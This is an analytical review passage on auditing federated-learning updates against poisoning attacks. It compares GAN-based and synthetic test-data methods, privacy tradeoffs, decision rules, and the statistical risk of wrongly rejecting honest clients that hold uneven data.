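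In 2019, four of PDGAN's authors also helped publish an attack in which a participant uses a GAN to generate poisoned data, without needing real examples of the class under attack. For example, a participant with no images of 7s could generate some from the shared model and then train on them with the label 1.

### Whether the generator needs outside data

Zafar, Teixeira and Toor (2025) object in *Robust Federated Learning Against Poisoning Attacks* that Zhao and colleagues' method needs an external dataset to train the GAN, which they argue violates the privacy principle of federated learning. Their defence trains its generator using only the shared model.

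This seems to conflict with the PDGAN abstract, which describes reconstructing training data from model updates, but the two descriptions are compatible if the method uses both updates and outside images. The generator could learn from the updates what distinguishes one class from another, while the discriminator learns from the outside images what a realistic image looks like. Realism matters because a classifier can assign high confidence to an image that looks like noise to a person. A generator trained only to produce images that the classifier labels correctly may produce such noise, and a model's accuracy on those images might be a poor measure of its accuracy on real digits.

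If PDGAN does need outside data, it is less useful, because a server with enough labelled examples of the right kind could test the participants' models on them directly. The GAN would still help if the outside examples were few, unlabelled or somewhat different from the participants' data. For example, a hospital network might have public scans from an older type of machine and use the participants' updates to generate scans more like the current ones.

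The claim about privacy is less convincing, because collecting outside data violates the participants' privacy only if the data come from them. Public images or examples from paid volunteers reveal nothing about the participants. In such cases the difficulty is practical, because suitable data may not exist or may be expensive to label.

### Whether reconstruction defeats the purpose of federated learning

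People take part in federated learning so that their data stay on their own devices. A server that can produce realistic copies of those data has recovered part of what the participants meant to keep private. Abad and colleagues note that an adversary can use a GAN's generator to reconstruct private data. *Exploiting Defenses against GAN-Based Feature Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020) treats a server that trains a GAN on participants' updates as malicious, whereas PDGAN's server does something similar as part of its normal operation.

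How much the generated examples reveal depends on what each class contains. In MNIST, each class contains digits by many writers, so a typical 7 reveals nothing about any of them. In a face-recognition system, each class may be one person, so a typical example of the class is a picture of that person. *The Federation Strikes Back* notes that GAN attacks generally reproduce a class and not an exact training image, but this does little to protect privacy when the class is a single person.

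The audit also conflicts with a common safeguard called secure aggregation, which lets the server learn the sum of the updates but not the individual ones. Suppose two participants have the values 0.4 and 0.5 for a parameter. They agree on a secret random number, say 7, which one adds and the other subtracts. The server receives 7.4 and −6.5 and can calculate the correct sum of 0.9, but neither number alone reveals a participant's value. A model made of such numbers would score no better than chance, so PDGAN cannot use its accuracy to judge the participant. Every audit that scores participants' models one by one on an ordinary server has this problem, whether its test data are real or generated.

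Participants can also protect themselves by adding random noise to their updates. Differential privacy is a mathematical standard that uses a privacy budget, ε, to determine how much noise to add. A smaller budget means more noise and, usually, a less accurate model. In *Mitigating Cross-client GANs-based Attack in Federated Learning* (2023), a GAN attack still produced recognisable images when participants added noise with a nominally very strict budget of 0.1. Differential privacy limits what an outsider can learn about one record or one participant, depending on how the designer applies it. It doesn't hide what thousands of similar records have in common, so this result does not necessarily contradict the mathematical guarantee.

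The same result suggests that PDGAN might keep working when participants add noise, but other protections would probably stop it from working. Abad and colleagues describe a defence in which participants use a GAN to distort their own training images so that an attacker's GAN learns the wrong distribution. PDGAN's generator would too, and the server would then test the participants' models on misleading images.

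Zhao and colleagues could reply that the audit gives the server no new information. A server that receives individual updates can try to reconstruct data from them with or without an audit, so participants who don't trust it already need secure aggregation. Even secure aggregation doesn't fully protect them against a malicious server. *The Federation Strikes Back* describes an attack in which the server sends different parameters to different participants so that only one returns a nonzero update, and the sum then reveals that participant's update.

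This reply is more convincing if the server is malicious than if it is honest. An honest operator who never tries to reconstruct data can leak only the updates. With PDGAN, the same operator also has a trained generator and realistic examples, which an employee could misuse or a hacker could steal. The operator could reduce this risk by deleting the examples after each round, or by running the audit in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. Abad and colleagues report that researchers have already used such hardware to protect the averaging step. If the generator ran there too, the operator would need to see only which participants had passed.

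## Making the test data without outside examples

A server with no suitable images of its own can make test data from the shared model. Zafar and colleagues published two versions of a method for doing this. The results below come from the later version, *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Using Generative Adversarial Networks*, except where stated. Other designs build the test data only once or start from a small set of real examples.

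### The shared model as a fixed judge

Zafar and colleagues replace the GAN's discriminator with the current shared model, which the clients have already trained on real images. The server keeps that model's parameters fixed and trains only the generator.

1. The generator receives random numbers and a class, such as "7", and produces an image.
2. The shared model calculates the probability of each class for that image.
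3. The server adjusts the generator's parameters to raise the probability of the requested class.
4. After many repetitions, the generator produces the same number of images for each class. These are the audit set.
5. The server runs each returned model on the audit set and calculates its accuracy or loss.

The generator's training minimises

generator loss = average of ℓ(D(G(*z*, *y*)), *y*) over random inputs *z* and classes *y*

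G(*z*, *y*) is the generated image, D is the shared model, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that D assigns to *y*. If D assigns a probability of 0.2 to the label 7 for an image meant to be a 7, the loss is 1.61. If training raises that probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11.

This solves PDGAN's labelling problem because the server chooses each image's label before the generator makes the image. But the shared model's accuracy still limits how accurate the label can be.

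Zafar and colleagues want the images to follow the shared model's decision boundaries, which separate one class from another, but the images don't have to look real. An honest client starts from the shared model and changes it a little, so its model should still classify most of the images as the shared model does. If a client sends random parameters, its model will have quite different boundaries and misclassify most of the images.

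The audit therefore measures how closely a client's model agrees with the last shared model, rather than its accuracy on real data. A client may score lower because its training corrected one of the shared model's mistakes.

### Three rules for accepting updates

Zafar and colleagues compare three ways of turning the scores into decisions:

- **Fixed cut-off:** accept every model that scores above a level chosen in advance.
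- **Mean:** accept every model that scores above the average for that round.
- **Two clusters:** divide the scores into a high group and a low group with k-means, a standard grouping method, and accept one group. In the first version of the paper, the server accepts the larger group.

Suppose ten honest clients score 98, 97, 97, 96, 96, 96, 94, 94, 93 and 89%. The mean is 95%, so the mean rule rejects four honest clients. The next table applies the rules to this round and three other invented ones.

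| Clients in the round | Fixed cut-off of 80% accepts | Mean rule accepts | Larger cluster contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten honest, scoring 89% to 98% | All 10 | 6 honest | 6 honest |
| The same ten early in training, each scoring 25 points lower | None | 6 honest | 6 honest |
| Seven honest, scoring about 95%, and three attackers at 10% | 7 honest | 7 honest | 7 honest |
| Four honest, scoring about 95%, and six attackers at 10% | 4 honest | 4 honest | 6 attackers |

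The mean rule rejects at least one client whenever the scores differ. It is most accurate during a crude attack, because the attackers' low scores pull the mean well below the honest clients' scores.

Accepting the larger cluster is risky even when attackers are a minority overall. If 30 of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks ten at random, attackers outnumber honest clients in about 4% of rounds, or about eight in 200. In the first version of the paper, a digit classifier trained with the cluster rule had only 11% accuracy when 30% of clients sent reversed updates. The later results for similarly distributed data show no such drop in accuracy. Accepting the higher-scoring cluster instead would avoid the problem.

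The median score was also tried as a cut-off in the first version, but Zafar and colleagues found that it sometimes failed in rounds where more than half of the chosen clients were malicious.

### Results with fairly even data

The experiments used 100 clients, of which the server picked ten in each of 200 rounds. The datasets were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 10%, 20% or 30% of the clients were malicious. They carried out four indiscriminate attacks:

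- random noise in place of a trained model
- label flipping, which means training on false labels
- sign flipping, which reverses the direction of the update
- inner-product manipulation, which sends an update pointing against the average honest one

A parameter, α, controlled how evenly the researchers divided the classes among the clients. Every client has a similar mixture of classes at α = 100, while at α = 0.1 most of a client's examples typically belong to a few classes.

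With nearly even data, the audit caught all the malicious updates, and accuracy mostly stayed at its normal level. The table shows the final model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the data is still fairly even (α = 10), with 30% malicious clients in the attack columns. The "Median" defence combines the updates by taking the median of each parameter.

| Method | No attack | Random noise | Label flipping | Sign flipping | Inner-product manipulation |
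|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 88% | 11% | 62% | 10% | 10% |
| Median | 88% | 18% | 84% | 72% | 10% |
| Audit, fixed cut-off | 56% | 56% | 56% | 55% | 56% |
| Audit, mean | 87% | 87% | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| Audit, two clusters | 88% | 87% | 87% | 87% | 87% |

These attacks had almost no effect on the model under the mean and cluster rules. With plain averaging or the median, inner-product manipulation reduced the model's accuracy to that of random guessing.

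The fixed cut-off also stopped every attack, but on CIFAR-10 it accepted only 3% of honest updates, so the model learned little after the first rounds. The server may have accepted everybody for about six of the 200 rounds and nobody afterwards, which would fit the 3% figure.

In the first version of the paper, a fixed cut-off kept accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 86% to 88%, so the method can work on this dataset, but only if the operator finds a suitable cut-off. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that the right cut-off may vary between models and datasets. An operator without real test data would have trouble finding the right one, or noticing that the chosen one was wrong.

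### Results with very uneven data

The results in Zafar and colleagues' table contradict their claim that the method also preserves accuracy when the data are very uneven. At α = 0.1, the model trained with the mean rule fell to 10% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST with no attacker present, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. On MNIST, it fell to 11% when 30% of clients flipped their labels.

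The rejections account for part of the problem. The table shows the share of honest updates that each rule accepted at α = 0.1 when nobody attacked.

| Dataset | Fixed cut-off | Mean | Two clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3% | 61% | 73% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3% | 36% | 26% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3% | 57% | 64% |

The paper's appendix nevertheless describes the share of honest updates kept as consistently high in all scenarios.

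Rejecting many updates does not always ruin a model. The mean rule rejected 43% of honest updates on CIFAR-10 in the same test, yet it did better than the rival methods in most comparisons across the attacks on that dataset. The effect also depends on whose updates the server rejects. If the rejected clients hold most of the images of sandals and bags, the model may never learn those classes, however many other updates it receives.

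An audit can have high average detection rates even when the final model is inaccurate. On MNIST, with 30% of clients flipping labels, the mean rule caught 88% of malicious updates and kept 81% of honest ones, but the final accuracy was 11%. At those rates, the server would have accepted about 5.7 honest updates and 0.4 malicious ones in an average round. That comes to about 72 malicious updates over 200 rounds, and several may arrive in the same round.

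Attackers sometimes cause the mean rule to accept more honest updates. On MNIST at α = 0.1, it accepted 61% of honest updates when nobody attacked, 73% when 10% of clients flipped the signs of their updates, and 88% when 30% did. The same effect appears in the invented example, where the attackers' poor scores lowered the mean. It did not happen on Fashion-MNIST, where the rule accepted only 20% of honest updates when 30% of clients used inner-product manipulation.

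### When the shared model is a bad judge

The method assumes that the shared model is already reasonably good when the audit starts. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest training the first model with a few trusted clients, starting from a model trained elsewhere, or using another defence for the first rounds. *FedFG* makes the same criticism, noting that such an audit may fail if attackers strike early, and adds that generating data on the server can be unstable when clients' data are uneven.

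An early mistake could also reinforce itself, though this is an inference and not a finding of the paper. Suppose that in the first few rounds the server by chance picks clients with almost no sandal images. The shared model learns to classify some odd shape as a sandal, and the generator produces that shape whenever the server requests a sandal. Later, a client with thousands of real sandal images trains its model to recognise them. That model no longer classifies the odd shape as a sandal, so it scores badly on the generated images and the server rejects it. The shared model keeps its mistake, and the next generator copies it.

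This can happen without an attacker, so it could explain the collapse on Fashion-MNIST. When data is spread evenly across clients, the loop is much less likely to start, because any ten clients have examples of every class.

One experiment in the first version of the paper supports the general point that a better-trained judge helps. Zafar and colleagues trained the model on CIFAR-10 without attackers for 5 to 100 rounds, then added 10% malicious clients who planted a backdoor. With the median and cluster rules, the backdoor worked on about 60% of triggered images when the attackers joined after 5 or 10 rounds, but on only 20% when they joined after 100. Attackers who joined later may also have had fewer rounds in which to act.

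Backdoors were otherwise the method's clearest failure. In the first version, with 30% malicious clients on CIFAR-10, the trigger worked at least 96% of the time under every rule, while the model's ordinary accuracy stayed between 85% and 87%. The later version replaced the backdoor attack with inner-product manipulation.

The indiscriminate attacks in the later version are not designed to score well on generated images, but a more careful attacker could try to do so. Every chosen client receives the shared model, so a malicious client could train a similar generator and check its poisoned model on generated images before sending it.

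### Building the test data once from early models

*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes SafeFL, a method in which the server makes the audit set once from a sequence of early shared models, rather than making a new set in every round.

During these early rounds, the server groups the clients' updates by similarity and averages only the largest group, on the assumption that most clients are honest. It saves the shared model after each round. It then searches for a small set of artificial examples that move a model from an earlier saved state towards a later one when the model is trained on them. If real data taught the model to recognise coats between rounds 5 and 10, the artificial examples should teach it roughly the same thing.

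Like Zafar and colleagues' images, the examples need not resemble the clients' data, as long as they produce different losses for honest and malicious models. Unlike the images, which reflect only what the model currently predicts, the examples also reflect how it changed over several rounds. An attack that gets through the early grouping would still corrupt the examples.

SafeFL has two decision rules. The first accepts a client if its model's loss is below the median, so it rejects about half of the clients in every round, even when all are honest. The second clusters the losses and looks for outliers. Dou and colleagues tested SafeFL on five datasets and eleven attacks, including one designed to evade it. They report that it identified malicious clients better than earlier detection methods.

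*FedFG* moves the generator to the clients. Each client splits its model into a private part, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and a public classifier, which classifies the features. The client trains a generator to imitate the features and sends the generator and classifier to the server. The server combines the generators and tests each client's classifier on artificial features. This gives the server information about the clients' actual data without exposing any images, but a malicious client can tamper with its generator as well as its classifier.

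### Synthetic records from a few real ones (GuardFed)

*GuardFed* is a defence for tables of people's records, which make up much of the data that organisations want to pool. Its server needs a small amount of clean, real data, which it expands with synthetic records. In the experiments, the real data equalled 1% of the training set and the synthetic data another 4%. For a training set of 6,000 people, that would be 60 real records and 240 synthetic ones.

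The server makes the synthetic records with a Gaussian copula, a statistical method that handles the distribution of each column separately from the relationships between columns:

1. Replace each value with its rank in its column, as a number between 0 and 1. Someone older than 80% of the people in the table gets 0.80 for age.
2. Convert that number to the point on a standard bell curve with the same share below it. For 0.80, this is 0.84.
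3. Calculate how strongly the converted columns vary together.
4. Draw new rows at random from a bell-shaped distribution with the same relationships.
5. Reverse the conversion. A new value of 0.84 in the age column becomes 0.80, then the age that exceeds 80% of the ages in the real table.

Unlike a GAN, this method doesn't need long training, and the server can reuse the records in every round. But the method reproduces only simple relationships between pairs of columns. It also can't supply what the real records lack, so if none of the 60 people is over 70, none of the synthetic people will be either.

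The server uses the records to calculate a trust score for each client. GuardFed is only partly an accuracy audit, because the score combines the direction of the client's update with the fairness of its model:

trust = max(0, cosine of the client's update and a reference update) × e^(−τ × fairness gap)

The server produces the reference update by training a model on its own records, weighted so that group membership and outcome are unrelated. The fairness gap is the difference between two groups, such as men and women, in the share of actual positive cases that the model correctly identifies. The number τ sets how heavily unfairness counts. For a client with a cosine of 0.8 and τ = 2, a gap of 0.05 gives a trust score of 0.72, while a gap of 0.5 gives 0.29. With a cut-off of 0.5, the server would accept the first update and reject the second.

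The paper includes the fairness term because it considers attackers who want to make the model discriminate as well as lower its accuracy. In the hardest version of the attack, some malicious clients reverse the recorded sex or race in their data, while others send damaging updates. The researchers tested this on two datasets, COMPAS (for predicting reoffending) and Adult (for predicting income), with 20 clients per round, 20% of them malicious. The table gives the results for uneven data.

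| Method | COMPAS accuracy | COMPAS fairness gap | Adult accuracy | Adult fairness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 54.6% | unreliable | 78.3% | unreliable |
| Median | 65.3% | 0.258 | 82.1% | 0.018 |
| GuardFed | 65.8% | 0.055 | 82.6% | 0.015 |

The researchers treat a fairness gap as unreliable if accuracy is too low, since a model that guesses can be equally wrong about everyone.

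GuardFed protected accuracy only slightly better than the median, which needs no data on the server. GuardFed's main benefit was a much smaller fairness gap on COMPAS. On Adult, the median also had a small gap in this test, although it did worse under some of the other attacks.

Increasing the server's data from 1% to 10% of the training set raised accuracy and reduced unfairness, with most of the fairness gain achieved by about 4%. Accuracy changed by less than 1.5 percentage points as the share of attackers rose to 50%. Setting τ to 50, however, made the model fail completely under attack. The paper reports the quality of the final model but not how many honest clients the server rejected. Its tests cover only tabular data and attributes with two values.

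### Checking for bias and low confidence (REFD)

*Fabricated Flips* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) is mainly about attackers who have no training data. Such an attacker uses the shared model to generate artificial images, then trains on them with false labels. One version of the attack makes the model favour a single class, and the other makes it unsure about every class. The paper also presents a defence, REFD, which checks for both effects.

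The server needs a reference set of real, correctly labelled images, with the same number from each class. For each client's model, it calculates two values:

- The balance value B is 1 divided by the standard deviation of the number of images that the model assigns to each class. If the standard deviation is zero, B is 1.
- The confidence value V is the average probability that the model gives to its preferred class.

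With equal weights, the combined score is

D-score = 2 × B × V ÷ (B + V)

Suppose the reference set has 1,000 images, 100 from each of ten classes. These three models are invented.

| Model | Standard deviation of class counts | B | V | D-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| Assigns 460 images to one class and 60 to each of the others | 120 | 0.008 | 0.9 | 0.016 |
| Balanced but unsure | 5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.24 |

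The score is much more sensitive to bias than to low confidence, and a larger reference set makes this worse. With 10,000 images and the same proportions, B for the honest model falls to 0.02 and its D-score is 0.039, barely above the unsure model's 0.038. Huang and colleagues found no significant difference between 1,000 and 10,000 images, but based on the formula, the confidence value seems to contribute little with the larger set.

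REFD also never compares a model's answers with the correct labels. It uses the labels only to balance the reference set. A model that swapped every 1 with every 7 would still assign 100 images to each class, and if it were fully confident, it would score as well as a perfect model. Testing accuracy on the same images would reveal the swap with almost no extra work.

After scoring the models, the server rejects a fixed number with the lowest scores. Huang and colleagues rejected two of the ten in each round because 20% of their 100 clients were malicious. Even with a perfect ranking, this rule makes mistakes whenever a round doesn't have exactly two attackers. With random selection, about 32% of rounds have three or more, and the server accepts at least one of them. About 36% have fewer than two, and the server rejects at least one honest client.

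REFD still worked well against the attacks it was designed for. On very unevenly distributed Fashion-MNIST data, its accuracy was above 70% under one version of the attack and close to 75% under the other. Accuracy was about 40% with Bulyan, a defence that discards updates far from the rest and trims extreme values from what remains. On unevenly distributed CIFAR-10 data, REFD at least doubled Bulyan's accuracy. The two defences differed much less when the data was evenly distributed.

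REFD did less well against the Min-Max attack, which stays close to the honest updates and has very little effect on balance and confidence. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend using REFD together with other defences. They also warn that honest models may show low confidence early in training. Their main experiments used the datasets' own test images as the reference set, which is better data than most servers would have.

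### The cost of making the test data

Zafar and colleagues' server trains its generator again in every round. Each training step passes a batch of generated images forward through the generator and the shared model, then passes the gradients back through both. The amount of computation therefore grows with the number of steps and the size of the shared model.

Suppose the server trains for 1,000 steps per round on batches of 128 images. It then runs 128,000 images forward and backward through the model each round, or 25.6 million over 200 rounds. In the first version's CIFAR-10 experiments, a client went through its roughly 500 images ten times per round, processing about 5,000. Under these assumptions, the server would do about 25 times as much training as one client, not counting the generator.

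The server can train the generator while the clients train their models, so the audit delays a round only if the server finishes last. A server in a data centre may well be faster than a client's phone, but Zafar and colleagues still list the extra computation as a possible obstacle in large systems.

The other methods reduce this cost or move it elsewhere.

| Method | Real data on the server | When the test data are made | Main extra work |
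|---|---|---|---|
| Zafar and colleagues | None | Every round | Training a generator on the server |
| SafeFL | None | Once, after the early rounds | Fitting artificial examples to the saved models |
| *FedFG* | None | Every round | Training a generator on each client |
| *GuardFed* | 1% of the training set in the tests | Once | Training a reference model |
| REFD | 1,000 to 10,000 images in the tests | Never | Running each client's model on the images |

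REFD requires the least computation because it classifies each reference image once per client in the round. With 1,000 images and ten clients, that is 10,000 classifications per round.

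## Telling attackers from honest contributors with unusual data

A contributor can score badly in an audit for three reasons. The contribution may be malicious, an honest contribution may have had bad luck with the audit examples or the training run, or an honest contributor's data may differ from the audit set. These effects add up:

measured change in accuracy = effect of poison + effect of unusual data + chance

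An accuracy audit measures how much an update changes accuracy, but doesn't show why. If a hospital's update lowers accuracy by two points, the hospital may have falsified its labels, or it may treat mostly children while the audit set contains mostly adults. Raza, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, argue that accuracy alone can't show whether a client trained on honest or malicious data. An honest client's model can also be inaccurate because the client had few examples, trained too briefly or used poor training settings.

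### How much accuracy varies by chance

Suppose a model correctly classifies a share *p* of all the inputs it might receive. Score each audit example 1 if the model gets it right and 0 if not. These scores have an average of *p* and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *n* independent scores divides the variance by *n*. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between measured and true accuracy:

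standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For a model with 90% accuracy and 200 audit examples, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/200) = 0.021, or about two percentage points. Roughly 95% of measurements fall within two standard errors of the true accuracy, so this model would usually score between 86% and 94%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many examples. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error alongside every test score.

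An audit usually compares two models. If each were tested on its own 200 examples, the standard error of the difference would be √2 times the 2.1-point standard error for one model, or 3.0 points. Testing both models on the same examples reduces this, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores. Only the examples that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. If these make up a share *d* of the *n* examples and the models are about equally accurate, the standard error is roughly √(*d*/*n*). With *d* = 2% and *n* = 200, it is one point instead of three.

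*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a similar example for a test of 164 programming questions. Two language models' scores must differ by about 11 points to rule out chance at the usual 5% level, or by 8 points if the analysis pairs their answers question by question. Pairing and averaging over repeated attempts together lower the threshold to between 2 and 4 points. The benefit of pairing depends on how similar the two sets of results are. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026), pairing reduced the standard error by about 40% for digitally corrupted images, but by less than 10% for one extreme kind of disturbance.

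Even with pairing, a contributor who supplies 1% of the data may be undetectable. Suppose that person's poison lowers the model's true accuracy by 0.2 points. On 200 audit examples, that is an average of 0.4 more wrong answers, and the drop is far smaller than the standard error of one point. The operator would need about 20,000 audit examples to make the drop twice the standard error.

Randomness in training also makes it harder to tell attackers from honest contributors. *OmniMed-FL* (2026), a study of federated learning for medical diagnosis, reports that F1 scores varied by ±0.159 across identically configured runs on very uneven data. This is a rough estimate because it comes from only two random seeds, but variation of that size could easily hide a single client's effect.

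### Why most rejected messages can be honest

The share of rejections that are correct depends on how common attacks are. Suppose 10 of 1,000 messages are poisoned, and an audit catches all ten but wrongly rejects about 3% of the honest messages, as RONI did in 2010. The audit rejects 39 messages, about 29 of them honest. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of attacks, using the average of RONI's two false rejection rates, 2.95%.

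| Attacks among 1,000 messages | Attacks rejected | Honest messages rejected | Attacks as a share of rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 29 | 3% |
| 10 | 10 | 29 | 26% |
| 100 | 100 | 27 | 79% |

Rejecting 29 of 990 honest messages matters little if the operator only discards them, because plenty remain to train on. But if the operator also bans whoever supplied a rejected message, and each message came from a different person, about three-quarters of the banned people would be innocent, and the model would lose everything they might have supplied later.

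Honest people who contribute often are more likely to have at least one message rejected. If each honest message has an independent 3% chance of rejection, the chance of at least one rejection is 46% after 20 messages and 95% after 100. An operator who bans people after one rejection would therefore eventually ban almost every regular contributor. A more lenient cut-off would reduce these bans but, like a lower β in Collinge and colleagues' rule, would also let in more poison.

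### Ten clients with one digit each

A larger audit set reduces the effect of chance, but unusual data can cause false rejections even when the set is very large. An experiment in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* shows this in an extreme case. Ten honest clients trained a simple classifier of handwritten digits. One client had only 0s, another only 1s, and so on. An attacker added five fake clients, called sybils, whose data consisted of 1s labelled as 7s. In each of 3,000 rounds, every client trained on a batch of 50 images.

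The server scored each client's update by how much it changed the shared model's accuracy on 10,000 audit images, split evenly among the ten digits, and rejected updates that scored below zero. Every client except the honest client with the 1s scored below zero in every round.

Enforcing this rule would have excluded all five attackers (a true detection rate of 100%) and nine of the ten honest clients (a false rejection rate of 90%). Attackers made up 36% of the clients that failed and 33% of all clients, so failing the audit was almost no evidence of malice.

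The honest clients failed because each one's update, applied alone, made the shared model less accurate. A client with only 7s trains the model to give the label 7 a higher probability on almost any image. Suppose this raises accuracy on 7s from 90% to 98% but lowers accuracy on every other digit from 90% to 88%. Sevens make up a tenth of the audit set, so the gain on 7s adds 0.8 points to overall accuracy, the loss on the other digits subtracts 1.8, and the client scores −1.

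The same update is useful when the server averages it with updates from clients that hold the other digits. Each client pushes the model towards predicting its own digit, but these pushes largely cancel out, leaving what each client has taught the model about the shape of its digit. An audit that tests updates one at a time misses this joint benefit.

The client with the 1s was probably an exception because of the attack. In a related test, two sybils reduced the shared model's accuracy on 1s from 96.5% to zero. With five sybils, an update from the only client with correctly labelled 1s could restore enough accuracy on 1s to outweigh its harm to the other digits.

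Few real groups of contributors are this uneven, and a cut-off of zero rejects any honest update that lowers accuracy. The researchers were also arguing for a rival defence that compares clients' updates with each other. But their result shows that a large, balanced audit set isn't enough to prevent false rejections.

### Recent tests with uneven data

An obvious improvement is to compare clients with each other instead of with zero. Shrestha and Joshi (2026), in *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening*, measure each client's effect on accuracy and calculate

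relative score = (client's change − median change in the round) ÷ (1.4826 × median distance from that median)

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the changes are normally distributed. The server rejects any client whose relative score is below −3.5. It also rejects updates that are unusually large or point in an unusual direction.

Suppose six honest clients change accuracy by 0, −1, −2, −3, −3 and −4 points, and an attacker changes it by −20. A cut-off of zero rejects the attacker and five of the honest clients. The median change is −3 and the median distance from it is 1. The worst honest client therefore has a relative score of −0.7 and the attacker has −11.5, so the new rule rejects only the attacker.

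Shrestha and Joshi tested their method on MNIST with 50 clients, ten of which trained on false labels. The audit set had 1,000 images. In the table, a lower α means more uneven data, as in Zafar and colleagues' experiments. The third row is calculated from the rates above it.

| | α = 0.5 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious updates rejected | 95.8% | 88.6% |
| Honest updates rejected | 9.7% | 23.1% |
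| Honest updates as a share of all rejections | 29% | 51% |
| Final accuracy with rejection | 98.4% | 95.3% |
| Final accuracy when low scores only reduce a client's weight | 98.4% | 96.4% |

This is far better than rejecting nine honest clients out of ten, but when the data was very uneven, about half of the rejections were mistakes. Reducing the weight of suspicious updates worked slightly better than rejecting them, and both did much better than plain averaging, which reached 73% and 80%. The experiment covered one easy dataset and one kind of attack.

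*PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026) tested two earlier accuracy audits, VBFL and LBFL, for networks without a central server. In both, some participants act as validators, who briefly retrain other participants' models on their own data and vote on the resulting change in accuracy. LBFL also factors in how much data and training each participant reports.

The networks had 20 participants, who held moderately uneven sets of tissue images (α = 0.5). With no attackers, VBFL excluded 10% of honest updates and LBFL excluded 81%, even though the researchers had chosen the most lenient settings at which each system could still train. They explain that a validator compares other models with one fitted to its own mixture of classes, so even honest models tend to look worse.

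The researchers also counted how many participants each system excluded at least once during 50 rounds. Over five attacks, with four attackers in each network, each system excluded 12 of the 20 attackers. VBFL also excluded 25 of the 80 honest participants, and LBFL excluded 42. Attackers therefore made up 32% of the participants VBFL excluded and 22% of those LBFL excluded, compared with the 20% expected from excluding participants at random.

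VBFL and LBFL excluded 40% and 50% of honest updates, respectively, even with evenly divided data, no attackers and the systems' original settings, so uneven data was not the only cause of these exclusions. Chance may explain much of this, since a cut-off near zero would reject about half of all honest updates if their effects on accuracy were centred on zero.

False rejections can fall mainly on the contributors with the rarest data. In *PVBRF-ID* (2026), a study of attack detection on oilfield networks, a strict limit on the size of updates rejected 43.5% of honest updates. The system accepted 82% of updates from the third of sites with the most typical data, but only 34% from the third with the least typical. The sites with the highest rejection rates had the examples of rare attacks that the shared model most needed. Loosening the limit reduced false rejections to 0.9% and slightly improved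 the model, even during an attack that reversed the direction of updates. The study tested a limit on update size, but an accuracy audit that favours typical data could have the same effect.

Other tests found smaller losses of honest contributions. *MURIM* (2025), which drops clients with low reliability scores, removed no honest clients from networks of 10 to 500 clients with MNIST data divided unevenly among them. More lenient cut-offs let more dishonest clients remain. In *FUSE* (2026), a screening method designed for fairness rejected 3.5% of updates from the honest clients whose data the model handled worst on CIFAR-10, and 5.7% on MNIST. Under some attacks, however, the honest clients it removed were those with the least typical mixtures of classes.

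### Scores for each class

Scoring each class separately can distinguish some contributors who have the same overall score. The next table compares the client from the earlier example, who has only 7s, with an attacker who labels 1s as 7s. The numbers are invented and show changes in accuracy in percentage points.

| Client | On 7s | On 1s | On each other digit | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, with only 7s | +8 | −2 | −2 | −1 |
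| Attacker, labelling 1s as 7s | +2 | −12 | 0 | −1 |

The attacker's data harms accuracy mostly on one digit, while the honest client's data harms it across nine. But an honest client whose 7s look like other people's 1s could get nearly the same scores as the attacker.

Class scores are also less precise than overall accuracy. With 20 audit images per digit and 90% accuracy, the standard error is 6.7 percentage points for one digit and 2.1 for all 200 images. If the server rejects any client that fails on a single digit, and each of the ten tests independently rejects 3% of honest clients, the server will reject 26% of honest clients overall.

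*FedVal* (Valadi, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) uses class scores to weight each client in the average instead of accepting or rejecting it. The server compares a client's loss on each class with the average client's loss on that class, and gives more importance to classes that the clients' models handle badly. With the initial setting, a class whose loss is twice the overall average counts eight times as much. A client that does well on such a class can therefore gain influence even if it is mediocre on the others.

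Valadi and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10 when 70% of clients had no examples of two of the ten classes. Their method learned those two classes, while most of the others they compared had almost zero accuracy on them. On a collection of handwriting divided by author, their method reached 53% accuracy on the underrepresented lowercase letters, compared with 32% for plain averaging. About ten audit images per class were enough for it to resist the attacks they tested on CIFAR-10.

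These results support class scores, but the first test was easier than the one-digit experiment because the clients with the two rare classes also had all the other classes, so their models were better overall. A client with only one digit could still get a low score, because its harm to the other nine classes might outweigh its benefit to one.

### Scores accumulated over rounds

A server can wait for repeated failures before it excludes anyone. If chance moves a client's score by about one point per round, it moves the average over 25 independent rounds by about 0.2 points, so an honest client with ordinary data is much less likely to fail through bad luck.

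This works fully only if the server uses new audit examples each time. As Wang points out, repeating a test on the same questions doesn't measure the error that comes from the choice of questions. If a fixed audit set happens to contain several images that a client's model finds hard, that client may lose points in every round.

Accumulating scores also doesn't help a client whose data are always unusual. If such a client scores −1 on average, more rounds only strengthen the evidence that its average score is negative. In the one-digit experiment, for example, the nine honest clients failed 3,000 times in a row.

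Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *AntiFLipper*, tested a system in which protected software on each client's device measures the shared model's accuracy on the client's own labelled data in each round. A client that has falsified its labels should report low accuracy, because the model's correct answers count as mistakes. The server lowers the client's trust score in proportion to the square of the gap between its accuracy and the average, if its accuracy is below average. It records a violation whenever trust is below a cut-off, and excludes the client after six violations.

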